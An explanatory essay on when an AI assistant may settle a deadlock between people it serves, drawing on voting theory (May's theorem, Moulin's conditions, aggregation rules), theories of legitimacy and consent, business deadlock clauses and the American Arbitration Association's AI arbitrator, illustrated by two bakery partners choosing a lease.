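# When an AI system may break a deadlock among the people it serves

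## What a deadlock is, and why the votes alone cannot end it

An AI system acts as a tie-breaker when it settles a question that the people who share it cannot settle themselves. Suppose Rosa and Piet own a bakery in equal shares and have to sign one of two leases. Rosa wants the shop on Mill Street, and Piet wants the one on Station Road. Their partnership agreement gives each one vote and has no clause about ties. They share an AI assistant that handles the accounts and the post, so it has read everything either of them has written about both shops. After a third evening of argument, they ask it to choose.

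Rosa and Piet are stakeholders because the decision affects their interests and the assistant is there to serve them. They are in a deadlock, a split that the group's own procedure cannot resolve. A tie-breaker is anything that ends a deadlock, such as a coin toss, a clause in a contract, a respected relative or an AI system. People disagree about when an AI system may act as a tie-breaker and what rule it should follow if it does. Their arguments draw on voting theory, political philosophy and the older practice of settling disputes through third parties.

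Requests like this are already common. In November 2025 OpenAI began testing group chats, in which several people share one conversation with ChatGPT, in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later it began extending them worldwide. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) recommended the feature to partners, roommates and coworkers for choosing a restaurant that suits everybody and for "settling a friendly debate with an impartial referee". Up to twenty people can join through an invitation link. ChatGPT answers when someone mentions it by name and otherwise judges from the conversation whether to reply. In September 2026 OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users and announced that the company was opening ChatGPT to shared use by people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Holt (2026), in *ChatGPT Space is a shared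 hub for work projects*, reported the same day that ChatGPT was also coming to the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams.

Some couples bring their quarrels to one assistant that both partners use, rather than each consulting a separate adviser. Vox told of a man named Sadler whose wife had put a short outing on their calendar, thinking the time was free, while he took it as disregard for his schedule. He opened a group chat and asked ChatGPT to act as a neutral mediator and tell them what to do next. It answered that they had "a classification problem" and suggested that in future they ask each other whether a plan is only an idea or already fixed. Rhea Mathew, a marketing professional in Mumbai, told the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle that she and her partner sometimes paste in their chats and "ask for a neutral take" when an argument starts to repeat itself. These are anecdotes,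 and neither couple quite asked for a ruling. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* gives a formal version of this arrangement, in which every user is a principal, someone on whose behalf the agent acts, and somebody outside sets the users' priority weights. Equal partners would presumably insist on equal weights, which would leave Rosa and Piet still deadlocked.

### Even votes, vetoes and empty chairs

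Groups get stuck in different ways, and a tie-breaker does something different in each. The simplest case is an even vote, in which everyone's vote has equal weight and each side gets the same number.

A veto can cause a deadlock even when the votes are not tied. Suppose a housing co-operative's rules require all ten members to agree before it borrows money, and nine are in favour and one is against. The co-operative is deadlocked because it lacks the agreement its rules require. But those rules exist partly to protect the member who objects, and a tie-breaker that approves the loan takes that protection away. Nobody in a simple five-against-five vote has a comparable protection to lose. When there are only two people, a vote of one against one is both a tie and a refusal of consent on each side. Whether a tie-breaker would take away a protection then depends on whether Rosa and Piet's agreement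 means "the majority decides" or "neither of us can bind the other".

A missing quorum means that too few members have turned up for a vote to count. Often the members don't disagree, so there is no deadlock by the definition above. An AI system that decided anyway would be deciding in place of the absent voters. The exception is when a faction stays away to stop the vote, because its absence then works as a veto.

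It also matters what the people are split about. A fact split is a disagreement about what is true. If Rosa thinks that four hundred people walk down Station Road before nine in the morning and Piet thinks nine hundred, somebody could stand on the pavement and count. An interest split is a disagreement about what each side wants or values, such as when Rosa wants to work near home and Piet wants a bigger kitchen, and a count would not settle it. OpenAI's advertisement includes both kinds without distinguishing them. A friendly debate is often about something one can look up, while a restaurant that suits everyone is a matter of taste.

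Most real quarrels contain some of both, and deciding which kind a quarrel is can favour one side. When ChatGPT told the couple in the Vox story that they had a classification problem, it turned a complaint about consideration into a question about what a calendar entry meant. That may well have been good advice, but it was also a step towards an answer, because it treated the spouse who felt slighted as having misread the calendar.

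### Two options: May's theorem and the even split

*A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) answers whether a better voting method could end a deadlock between two options, like Rosa and Piet's. It sets out the conditions that only majority rule meets among all aggregation rules, the procedures that turn individual preferences into one group choice.

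The set-up, in the notation of Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, is simple. Each voter counts as +1 if they prefer option x, −1 if they prefer option y, and 0 if they are indifferent. The group result is also +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means a tie. Majority rule gives +1 when the +1s outnumber the −1s, −1 when it is the other way round, and 0 when the two are level. May placed three conditions on a rule:

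- Anonymity: swapping the names of the voters does not change the result.
- Neutrality: swapping the names of the options swaps the result in the same way.
- Positive responsiveness, or monotonicity in the wording of *Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022): if the result is a tie or already favours x, and one voter moves towards x, then x wins outright.

Majority rule meets all three conditions, and May proved that no other rule does. By anonymity, only the number of supporters on each side matters. If the numbers are level, exchanging the names x and y leaves them level, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the exchange to reverse the result. The only result that stays the same when reversed is 0, a tie. By positive responsiveness, adding one supporter of x to a level count must then give x the win, and further supporters keep it there. The same holds for y, so the rule must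 be majority rule.

People usually cite the theorem in favour of majority rule. For a deadlocked pair, the middle step is the important one. It shows that any rule that treats the voters alike and the options alike must give a tie when the votes are equal, so the tie is not a defect of majority rule that a cleverer rule would avoid.

Suppose a voting rule is anonymous and neutral and always picks one winner, with no ties allowed. Take any even number of voters, half of whom prefer A to B and half B to A, and suppose the rule picks A.

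1. Swap the names of the two options on every ballot. By neutrality, the winner must now be B.
2. Look at the pile of ballots after the swap. It still has equal numbers for A and for B; only the people who cast them have changed places. By anonymity, the winner must still be A.

The two cannot both hold, and starting from B leads to the same contradiction, so no such rule exists. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives this proof for two voters and two options, as in the bakery. The result is so simple that scholars tend to treat it as folklore and it never got a standard name. Xia calls it the ANR impossibility, after anonymity, neutrality and resolvability (always choosing one winner).

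An odd number of voters choosing between two options cannot tie if each of them has a preference and states it. If one member of a committee of five abstains, the other four can split two to two.

### More than two options

A third shop might help, since Rosa and Piet could then compromise. The economist Hervé Moulin worked out exactly when adding options helps. *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) states his result for n voters who each rank m options from best to worst. An anonymous and neutral rule that always gives one winner exists if and only if m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n that are greater than 1, where the same divisor may appear more than once. Moulin set this as a problem with hints, and *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) contains a proof.

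Divisors matter because of the same swapping argument. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Rename A as B, B as C and C as A, and the ballots become BCA, CAB and ABC, which is the same set as before. An anonymous rule must therefore pick the same option as it did the first time, but a neutral rule must pick a different one, because every option has been renamed. So three voters can deadlock over three options, even though three is an odd number. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, and Feys (2026) uses it in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* as a standard case of a tie with no fair winner. Ballots with the same property exist whenever the number of options, m, is a sum of suitable divisors of the number of voters, n, because the options can then be arranged in cycles of those lengths.

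For two voters the only divisor above 1 is 2, and 3 is not a sum of 2s, so a rule does exist for Rosa, Piet and three shops, but they would not want it. Suppose Rosa ranks Mill Street first, Piet ranks Station Road first, and both rank the third shop, on Harbour Lane, last. Swapping the names of Mill Street and Station Road leaves the pile of ballots unchanged, so neither of those shops can win and the rule has to choose Harbour Lane.

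To exclude such results one adds efficiency: never choose an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. Moulin's condition then becomes stricter. A rule exists if and only if n has no prime divisor less than or equal to m. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, give the equivalent form that n and m! (the product of all whole numbers up to m) have no common divisor above 1. Every even number is divisible by 2 and every real choice has at least two options, so for an even number of voters the stricter condition always fails. Working out both conditions for small groups gives this:

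| Voters | Numbers of options for which a rule exists | The same, if the rule must also be efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | any odd number from 3 | none |
| 3 | any number not divisible by 3 | 2 |
| 4 | any odd number from 3 | none |
| 5 | any number not divisible by 5 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 6 | none | none |
| 7 | any number not divisible by 7 | 2 to 6 |

Five flatmates choosing among three holidays can therefore avoid a tie if they use the right method. In one described by Ozkes and Sanver, they count first choices, keep only the holidays with the most, and repeat the count among those until no more drop out. If the first count is two, two and one, the flatmate whose favourite dropped out decides between the other two holidays. Better-known methods are less reliable. Bubboloni and Gori point out that the Borda count, which awards points by rank, can produce a tie unless there are two options and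 an odd number of voters.

Ozkes and Sanver also consider a weaker requirement than full neutrality, that each option win for the same number of possible sets of ballots. With two people and two options, no anonymous rule can meet even this requirement if a unanimous wish must prevail. There are four possible pairs of ballots. Each shop wins one of them unanimously, and by anonymity the two mixed pairs must have the same winner, so one shop wins in three cases out of four.

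### What a tie-breaker has to bring in

An even split can produce a winner only if something outside the ballots decides it. Bubboloni and Gori describe two standard devices. One is a tie-breaking agenda, a ranking of the options fixed in advance, which favours an option. The other lets one member's preference decide, as with a chair's casting vote, and so favours that member. A coin toss avoids both kinds of favouritism but leaves the choice to chance. The remaining way to break the tie is to add information or judgement, and this is where an AI system seems to have most to offer.

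Feys proves a general version of the point that covers both sports and elections. If swapping two tied contenders would leave the available record unchanged, no rule that treats contenders alike can use that record to put one ahead of the other. The tie then stands unless somebody supplies what Feys calls "arbitrary external data", such as a coin flip or a seeding from before the contest. Chess organisers first compare a series of secondary scores from the games already played, and they toss a coin or use alphabetical order only if those scores fail to break the tie.

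An AI assistant has usually read far more than the ballots. Rosa's letters are not the mirror image of Piet's, so Feys's theorem does not rule out the assistant finding a difference between them. Rosa may have mentioned a bad knee, or Piet may have given way on the last two decisions. The theorem does establish that this difference did not come from the votes, and that somebody has to decide whether it should count. Even complete ratings of every option would leave open how to combine them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gives the example of two people choosing a restaurant, where one place may give them the most satisfaction in total while another is better for whichever of them is less pleased.

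An assistant that seems to be using judgement may be applying one of the older tie-breaking devices. An assistant that habitually chooses whichever option comes first in the message is applying a tie-breaking agenda. If it leans towards the person who typed the request, it has given that person a casting vote. Users of ChatGPT's group chats can write custom instructions for how it responds in a particular group, and these could also introduce a preference for a person or an option. Neither partner would be able to tell any of this from the answer alone.

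All of this applies mainly to interest splits. Neutrality is attractive when the options are two people's wishes, but much less so when one is a true statement and the other is false. If two partners disagree about how many people walk down Station Road, a morning's count supports one answer because it is correct, and the partner who guessed wrong has no grounds to complain of bias.

### The right to decide, and the power to bind

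Whoever loses the lease may fairly ask what gave the assistant the right to choose. A decider has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide, whatever people think, and perceived legitimacy if those affected believe it has that right. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), who call the second kind descriptive, argue that writers on technology often confuse the two. They expect the two to diverge especially often with automated decisions, because people take such systems to be objective and stop questioning what they use every day, and because the software is often proprietary and so hard to check. The Mumbai couple's trust that the assistant is neutral gives it perceived legitimacy. That trust may be well founded, but it doesn't establish that the assistant has the right to choose.

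Stone and Mittelstadt also separate the right to decide from deciding well. People can still object to a fair or accurate decision if the person who made it had no right to make it. Some philosophers disagree, holding that competence is enough to give someone that right. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, rejects their view and argues that the right to exercise power comes from authorisation by the people subject to it. Lazar uses "legitimacy" to mean using power within its proper limits and "authority" to mean the right to use it at all, so normative legitimacy, as defined above, is closer to Lazar's authority.

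Both works deal chiefly with governments, courts and large companies, whose decisions people cannot easily escape, whereas a couple can close the chat. How far the philosophers' worries apply to a bakery therefore depends largely on whether the assistant's answer binds anyone. In dispute resolution, a mediator is a third party who helps the disputants reach their own decision, while an arbitrator makes a binding decision that they have agreed to obey. ChatGPT acted as a mediator in the Vox story, giving the couple a reading of their quarrel and a suggestion, both of which they could ignore.

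Rosa and Piet could be asking for arbitration or advice. If they mean that they will sign whichever lease the assistant names, they have asked for arbitration. If they only want to hear what it would do, they will still be deadlocked after it answers, though one of them will have an extra argument. OpenAI's word "referee" does not settle which they mean. A referee's rulings are binding, but the players accepted that when they joined the game, and the referee applies existing rules.

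### Six views

One view, based on consent, is that the assistant may choose the lease only if Rosa and Piet agreed beforehand to be bound by its choice. Another would let it only apply a fixed rule that both partners could read before either knew whom it would favour. Defenders of chance, turn-taking and the status quo see no need for anyone's judgement in an even split, least of all a machine's. Others go further and would let the AI system decide on the merits wherever its judgement is better than that of the people it serves. Those who favour mediation want it to help the partners find terms both can accept, and to leave the signing to them. Some hold that only a person who must answer for the result may break the deadlock, however good the machine's advice.

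## The view that the parties must have agreed to be bound

Thomas Hobbes set out the idea behind this view in the fifth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). Even practised accountants get sums wrong, he wrote, and a result is not certain just because one person, or many people, reasoned their way to it. When two people dispute an account, they must therefore "by their own accord" choose an arbitrator, treat that person's reasoning as the right one and abide by the ruling. Otherwise they will come to blows or leave the dispute unsettled. Hobbes thought the same of debates of every kind.

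Two people who disagree about the total of an account disagree about a fact, because the account has a correct total. But that doesn't settle the dispute when each honestly believes they have found it. Neither has authority over the other, and a third party's judgement can override theirs only if both agree to be bound by it. Hobbes criticized people who call for right reason to settle a dispute but mean their own reason. He compared them to a card player who, after the dealer has turned up the trump suit, treats as trumps whichever suit he holds most of.

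The argument suits an even split well. May's theorem shows that Rosa's and Piet's votes on the two leases can only give a tie, but the partners may still agree on who should choose. If both promise to sign whichever lease the assistant names, the loser cannot complain that the other partner imposed the result. Much depends on when they promise. Before either knows the answer, each accepts a risk of losing in return for a chance of winning and an end to the dispute. Once they know it, the winner gives up nothing by agreeing, and the loser may refuse, which the promise was meant to prevent.

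On this view, the assistant's skill is a reason to choose it but does not give it the right to decide. If only Rosa has chosen the assistant, it is just her adviser, however brilliant it is. If the partners cannot agree on a tie-breaker, they don't have one, and they are left with two deadlocks. Defenders of consent accept this because they would rather leave some questions open than let one side choose who decides.

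### What arbitration adds to a promise

Rosa and Piet's agreement to "let the assistant decide" is vague, because they have not said whether it may pick a third shop or tell the winner to compensate the loser. Arbitrators have had a long time to work out what people need to know before they can sensibly agree to be bound by a stranger's decision.

An arbitration agreement sets out which disputes the arbitrator may decide, and under the US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 a court can set aside a ruling that exceeds those powers. The parties usually help choose the arbitrator. They can agree on a person, or an institution can send both of them the same list, from which each strikes the people it objects to and ranks the rest. The arbitrator has to disclose any connection that might cast doubt on their impartiality, and either side can then challenge the appointment. Each side gets a hearing,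 which may be entirely in writing. The United Nations model law on arbitration, which many countries have adopted, requires the arbitrator to treat the parties equally and to give written reasons unless the parties waive them.

A US judge can set aside an arbitrator's award for fraud, evident partiality or a refusal to hear relevant evidence, but generally not because the arbitrator misread the facts or the law. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013) the Supreme Court held that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stands "however good, bad, or ugly". This follows from the consent argument, because the parties bargained for the arbitrator's judgement rather than a judge's. They therefore depend mostly on the earlier safeguards, since nobody is likely to correct a bad decision later.

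The bakery's assistant has hardly any of this. The partners could supply some of it in ten minutes by writing down the question, agreeing what the assistant may read and asking for reasons. Disclosure is harder, because a human arbitrator knows whether she once worked for Piet's brother, but an assistant may favour whoever writes the longer messages without anyone, including its developer, knowing.

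### Clauses for a deadlocked board

Companies with two equal owners deadlock often enough that lawyers write tie-breakers into the founding documents. These clauses all depend on the owners' consent in advance, and they all have drawbacks.

The cheapest way to break a deadlock is a casting vote, a second vote for the chair when the board splits evenly. The British government's model articles for private companies include one by default. But whoever appoints the chair then wins every tie, so two owners with half the shares each no longer have equal power. Some companies rotate the chair each year, which restores the balance on average but gives each owner a reason to delay disputes until its own year.

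An independent director is a third board member whom both owners accept. This person can learn the business and hear both sides, which a casting vote doesn't provide for. But the owners have to agree on someone and pay them, and a person with no money in the company then decides every question that divides the owners.

In expert determination, the owners send a narrow question to a specialist, such as what the shares are worth to an accountant, and the answer binds them. The method suits disagreements about facts. It is quicker than arbitration, largely because it omits much of the procedure. The expert may hold no hearing and give no reasons, and courts seldom correct an honest mistake. An AI system that two partners ask to check a footfall estimate would be doing something close to this, but choosing their business strategy would go well beyond it.

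Buy-sell clauses end the deadlock by ending the partnership. In one common version, one owner names a price, and the other must either buy the first owner's half or sell their own at that price. Suppose each half of the bakery is worth 100,000 euros to either partner. If Rosa names 80,000, Piet buys her half for 20,000 less than it is worth. If she names 120,000, he sells her his half for 20,000 more than it is worth. She can rule out a loss only by naming 100,000, so she has a reason to name a fair price. This works only if both partners know the value and have the money. If Rosa knows that Piet can raise only 60,000, she can name 70,000, and he has to sell at a loss of 30,000. Even at a fair price, ending the partnership is a drastic way to settle a disagreement over two streets.

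### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that runs arbitrations and mediations, has come closest to testing the consent view with AI in practice. On 3 November 2025 it opened an AI arbitrator, at first only for construction disputes between two parties willing to argue on paper, without live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and built it with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, according to *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards.

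Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the party with a claim files it online, accepts the rules and pays a $2,500 fee. The other party has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the association refunds the fee, and if the parties' contract already calls for arbitration under the association, the case moves to the ordinary procedure.

If both parties agree, they exchange written arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each round. The AI system summarises each side's submissions, and both sides can comment on the summaries. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. A court can enforce the award unless the parties agreed at the start that it would only be advisory.

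The process keeps several traditional safeguards. Both parties expressly accept that the AI system will make a preliminary decision. Without that consent, a losing party might argue that the tribunal exceeded its powers by using AI, as lawyers pointed out in Akin's *International Arbitration*. The human arbitrator must disclose conflicts of interest, and the association replaces an arbitrator whom a party challenges for bias. But the parties have much less say in who decides, because the AI system chooses the human arbitrator, and any replacement, from the association's roster.

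The parties also cannot see how much the human contributed. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, they see the summaries and the final award, but never the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft. Sinnott, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, asked how much discretion the human would have over the draft. On paper the rules give complete discretion, but Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, notes that people who review a machine's recommendations tend to accept them even when they contain errors, a tendency known as automation bias. *The AI Arbitrator*, a defence of the service on the association's own site, answers that arbitrators who know they are part of an important experiment will be extra vigilant. That may be true of the early cases, but it is harder to believe once the service has handled thousands. The law firm Travers Smith suggested that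 parties would want to know, case by case, whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI system's decision. Since human review is part of what the parties agreed to, they have a fair claim to that information whether or not the law demands a human arbitrator. A Quebec court's annulment of an award for over-reliance on AI has made that legal question more pressing.

The association claims, on its own figures, that the service cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same figures in October 2025, from early testing, before the service had opened. The association also gave Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* an estimate of 30 to 45 days per case instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40 to 50 per cent if one compares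 the low ends and the high ends. The two estimates of time saved are not very consistent, and it seems best to treat all the figures as projections.

According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's briefing from May, the service had not issued its first award as of March 2026, in part because both parties must consent. A tie-breaker that needs both parties' consent will often fail to get it, because people in a dispute tend to distrust whatever the other side proposes, and a company that owes money may not want a faster ruling.

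The American Arbitration Association's service has since grown to accept commercial as well as construction cases, though its page gives no number of awards. The association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 show that the platform took only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California. Rosa and Piet therefore could not have used it to choose a lease, even if both had wanted to.

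### Trying out the judge beforehand

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, for a single party that wants to know how a dispute might turn out. The user uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, checks the AI system's list of issues and receives a simulated decision with reasons. No human arbitrator takes part, and the result is not binding. The launch slipped from June, when the law firm Dechert expected it, to August, the date given on the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page. That page describes the tool as "neutral by design" on the grounds that it works from one party's submission of both sides' arguments, but that party may not present the other side's case fairly.

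The simulator binds nobody, so one side can use it without the other's agreement. The American Arbitration Association markets it for planning strategy and preparing settlements, and warns readers in *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* not to confuse it with the AI arbitrator. But both products use the same reasoning and analysis, so the consent argument faces a problem that hardly ever arose in human arbitration. A company can simulate its case first and agree to the AI arbitrator only if it wins the simulation, while its opponent, who has not run the simulation, believes that both sides are taking a risk.

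A party can easily try out an AI system in private on the actual dispute, which nobody can do with a human arbitrator. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026), a presentation by the association's technology chief, lists parties using AI to simulate outcomes as something that already happens. Rosa can ask the assistant on Monday, alone and for free, which lease it would choose. If it picks the one she wants, she can make a seemingly generous offer on Tuesday to let it decide.

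The preview is imperfect because Rosa may describe Piet's case badly, the assistant may answer differently the second time, and in the association's process a human might change the draft. Even so, it makes the promise lopsided. The partners could disclose any earlier attempts, or use a system that neither has asked about the leases. They could also both run the simulation and compare results, but they would then be asking for advice and might not need a binding decision.

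### When a signature is not much of a choice

The consent argument is strongest when the parties have similar bargaining power and either could walk away. A builder and a developer can negotiate whether to allow an AI arbitrator, and *The AI Arbitrator*, an article by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, predicts such negotiations. Someone opening a phone account can't negotiate the terms. Bloomberg Government reported that the association expects its tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually. In those fields, one side usually writes the contract, and the other signs it or goes without the phone or the job. Although neither side knows who will win a particular future dispute, the company expects thousands of them and can study which tie-breaker tends to favor it, while the customer expects none and does not read the clause.

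Svetlana Gitman of the association told a Mayer Brown webinar that nobody can force a party to use the AI arbitrator. The current rules support her, because they call for the responding party's agreement after a claim has arrived. Quinn Emanuel, however, says the parties can also consent in advance. If a line in an employment contract came to count as that consent, an employee who had signed it could no longer refuse the AI arbitrator when a dispute arose.

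Defenders of consent can reply that each dispute should need a fresh agreement. A 2022 US law on sexual harassment and sexual assault offers a precedent, since it lets a person with such a claim go to court despite an arbitration clause they signed earlier, but still choose arbitration once the dispute exists. The same rule for AI tie-breakers would remove most of the objection about standard contracts. It would not help a small firm that opts for the AI arbitrator because it cannot afford anything else. The American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports that smaller companies and people without lawyers make up nearly 40 per cent of the association's commercial and construction cases. Gorer worries about a two-tier system in which these parties get the AI arbitrator and large companies get extended human deliberation. The cheaper tier may still be better than no decision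 at all, but that is an argument about access rather than choice.

The design of a form can also undermine consent. Until the July 2026 update, the American Arbitration Association's filing page selected a binding award by default. The association listed this among the defects it had fixed, and users now have to choose between a binding and an advisory award. On the consent view, the default was a serious defect because the award's whole authority comes from that selection.

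Some people affected by a decision never agree to be bound by it. The bakery's two employees are stakeholders, and one of them lives round the corner from Mill Street. The usual answer is that Rosa and Piet could have chosen Station Road without asking her, and that a tie-breaker receives only the power the partners already had. This seems right for a lease. It is less convincing when the parties hold their power on someone else's behalf, as parents and trustees do. Courts generally keep the final say on arrangements for children even when the parents have gone to arbitration.

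In the housing co-operative where one member of ten can veto a loan, the other nine might vote to let an AI system settle the matter. On the consent view, their vote gives the system no authority over the tenth member unless she has also agreed to let it decide, either now or in the rules she accepted when she joined.

### Consent to something that changes

A clause that two companies sign today may come into use in five years, when the AI system behind it will probably be a different one. The version of the American Arbitration Association's rules in force on the day of filing governs the case, but parties who signed earlier have no say over later versions. The association amended the rules in February 2026, less than four months after the launch, and says on its *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* page that it may refine them further as the technology advances. The rules also do not guarantee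 that the model will stay the same.

One could answer that arbitration clauses have always worked like this. People who name an institution in a contract don't know which arbitrator they will get, but they trust the institution to find someone suitable, and to find a replacement if that person retires. That is a decent answer, but a new arbitrator introduces herself to the parties and affects one case at a time. A software update can change the decision-maker in every pending case overnight, and two versions of a model may decide the same dispute differently.

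The July update shows that such changes can affect central parts of the process. Before the update, according to the American Arbitration Association, arbitrators could move on to the award amounts without completing the required review of the key issues, and the system could base an award on an unfinished analysis. Both faults concerned steps that the parties had agreed to rely on. An institution could meet the objection by naming the exact model version when a case opens, keeping it until the award, and asking for the parties' consent again if it has to change anything that matters.

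### Agreeing early, agreeing late

Suppose both landlords want an answer by Friday, and Rosa has savings but Piet has none. Piet will agree to almost any tie-breaker rather than lose both shops, while Rosa can hold out for the one she expects to favour her.

Hobbes would have held Piet to his promise. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* he argued that even a promise made out of fear, such as a prisoner's promise to pay a ransom, is binding unless the civil law releases the person who made it. Modern contract law more readily releases people whom the other party pressured with an improper threat, but it does not usually release people from bargains they made because time was short or money was tight. This seems the right place for the consent view to draw the line. All deadlocks put pressure on people, and if pressure alone cancelled consent, hardly anyone could agree to a tie-breaker. But if Rosa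 let the deadline approach on purpose, Piet has a good reason to say that she, and not the deadlock, forced him to agree.

The partners could avoid the pressure by agreeing on a tie-breaker when they open the bakery, before they disagree about anything. However, this conflicts with the demand for fresh consent. Early agreement is fair because nobody knows who will gain, but the partners also don't know what the dispute will be about or which model will decide it. If they wait until they know all of that, whoever expects to lose can refuse. The association's service mostly relies on late agreement, which helps explain its slow start.

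A right to withdraw eases the conflict if it expires before either partner can guess the decision. The partners might agree in advance that the assistant will break ties over premises and suppliers, but let either of them withdraw from the arrangement for a particular dispute until the assistant has received both sides' arguments. If they could withdraw after the decision, it would only be advice. Letting them withdraw after seeing the assistant's summaries would also be risky, because a partner who dislikes how it has described the case may guess that they will lose. The American Arbitration Association does not let one party withdraw alone once both have agreed, but the parties can withdraw together, or jointly pause the case for up to thirty days to try mediation.

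None of this controls how the assistant reaches its answer. Suppose Rosa and Piet agree early, confirm the agreement on the day, and hand over the same documents, and the assistant picks Mill Street because Rosa's letters are better written. Piet promised to obey, and the assistant stayed within the question they gave it. He might still object that he agreed to have it judge the shops, not the writing. But he would have grounds for complaint only if the partners had agreed beforehand on what the assistant could count as a reason, as well as on who would decide.

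## The view that the AI may only apply a fixed, published rule

Some people would let an AI system break a deadlock only by putting the stakeholders' stated preferences into a formula that all of them have read. Piet could not then complain about Rosa's better-written letters, because the assistant would have no power to take letters into account. Either partner could check the answer by hand, and neither would have to trust the assistant's judgement.

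Current AI systems can do the arithmetic. When Du told three language models which rule to apply to two users' ratings, they found the correct option in all 1,500 trials. Defenders of the view see it as an advantage that a spreadsheet could have done the same. They want the AI system to collect the preferences, make the calculation and show its working.

The idea draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) urged AI developers to use it in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They focused mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score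 well. When the people disagree, the reward model combines their views in a way nobody has specified. Conitzer and colleagues proposed adding a step in which a named function turns the individual rankings or ratings into a collective one. In their most radical version, the system answers each question by simulated vote. It drafts several answers, predicts how a representative group would rate each one, and returns the winner.

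An assistant that serves two bakers can ask for their ratings, so it doesn't need to predict them. The stricter view adopts Conitzer and colleagues' demand that somebody name the function, but they did not argue that an AI system may only apply it.

Later work has shown that developers who think they are measuring quality can easily apply a voting rule without noticing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on the most widely used kind of reward model, which scores each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. With unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for every answer, this method ranks the answers exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which changes the rule to Copeland's,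 which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins.

The same survey gives a reason to apply a rule directly instead of training a model to imitate it. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so its scores cannot all vary freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when everyone preferred the other, which the Borda count never does.

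### Three shops, three winners

A third shop has come up, on Canal Street, and Rosa and Piet each rate all three from 0 to 10.

| Option | Rosa | Piet | Sum | Product | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Mill Street | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| B: Canal Street | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| C: Station Road | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Rosa and Piet rank the shops in exactly opposite orders, so every vote between two shops ends one to one. The Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second, so each shop gets two points. But the ratings also show how strongly the partners feel, which is enough to distinguish the shops. Rosa's rating of shop x is r(x), and Piet's is p(x).

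- The sum rule chooses the shop with the highest r(x) + p(x). That is Mill Street, with 12.
- The Nash product rule chooses the shop with the highest (r(x) − r₀) × (p(x) − p₀), where r₀ and p₀ are what each partner gets without an agreement. It leaves out any shop that would put either partner below that level. If no agreement is worth zero to both, Canal Street wins with 28.
- The worst-off rule chooses the shop with the highest min(r(x), p(x)), the lower of the two ratings. That is Station Road, with 5.

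Under the sum rule, a point counts the same whoever gets it. Choosing Mill Street over Station Road gives Rosa five more points and Piet three fewer, so the rule favors Mill Street, no matter how unhappy Piet already was.

Under the worst-off rule, only the less satisfied partner's rating counts. This rules out Canal Street because Piet would lose a point there, although Rosa would gain two. The rule would even rank Station Road above a shop rated 10 by Rosa and 4.9 by Piet, which is hard to defend between business partners. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for putting the worst off first, but he meant it for the basic institutions of a society.

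The Nash product rule responds to proportional changes. Going from Mill Street to Canal Street cuts Rosa's rating by 30 per cent but doubles Piet's, so the product rises. Going from Canal Street to Station Road cuts Rosa's rating by 29 per cent and raises Piet's by only 25 per cent, so the product falls. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad approval over results that please one group at another's expense. In their example, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are the same, but the first answer has the higher product.

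### What one of Piet's points is worth

These calculations all treat a point from Piet as equal to a point from Rosa. But Piet may be someone who never gives anything more than a five. The table shows the winners and their scores when each of his points counts for more.

| One of Piet's points equals | Sum rule | Nash product rule | Worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of Rosa's | Mill Street (12) | Canal Street (28) | Station Road (5) |
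| 1.75 of Rosa's | Canal Street (14) | Canal Street (49) | Canal Street (7) |
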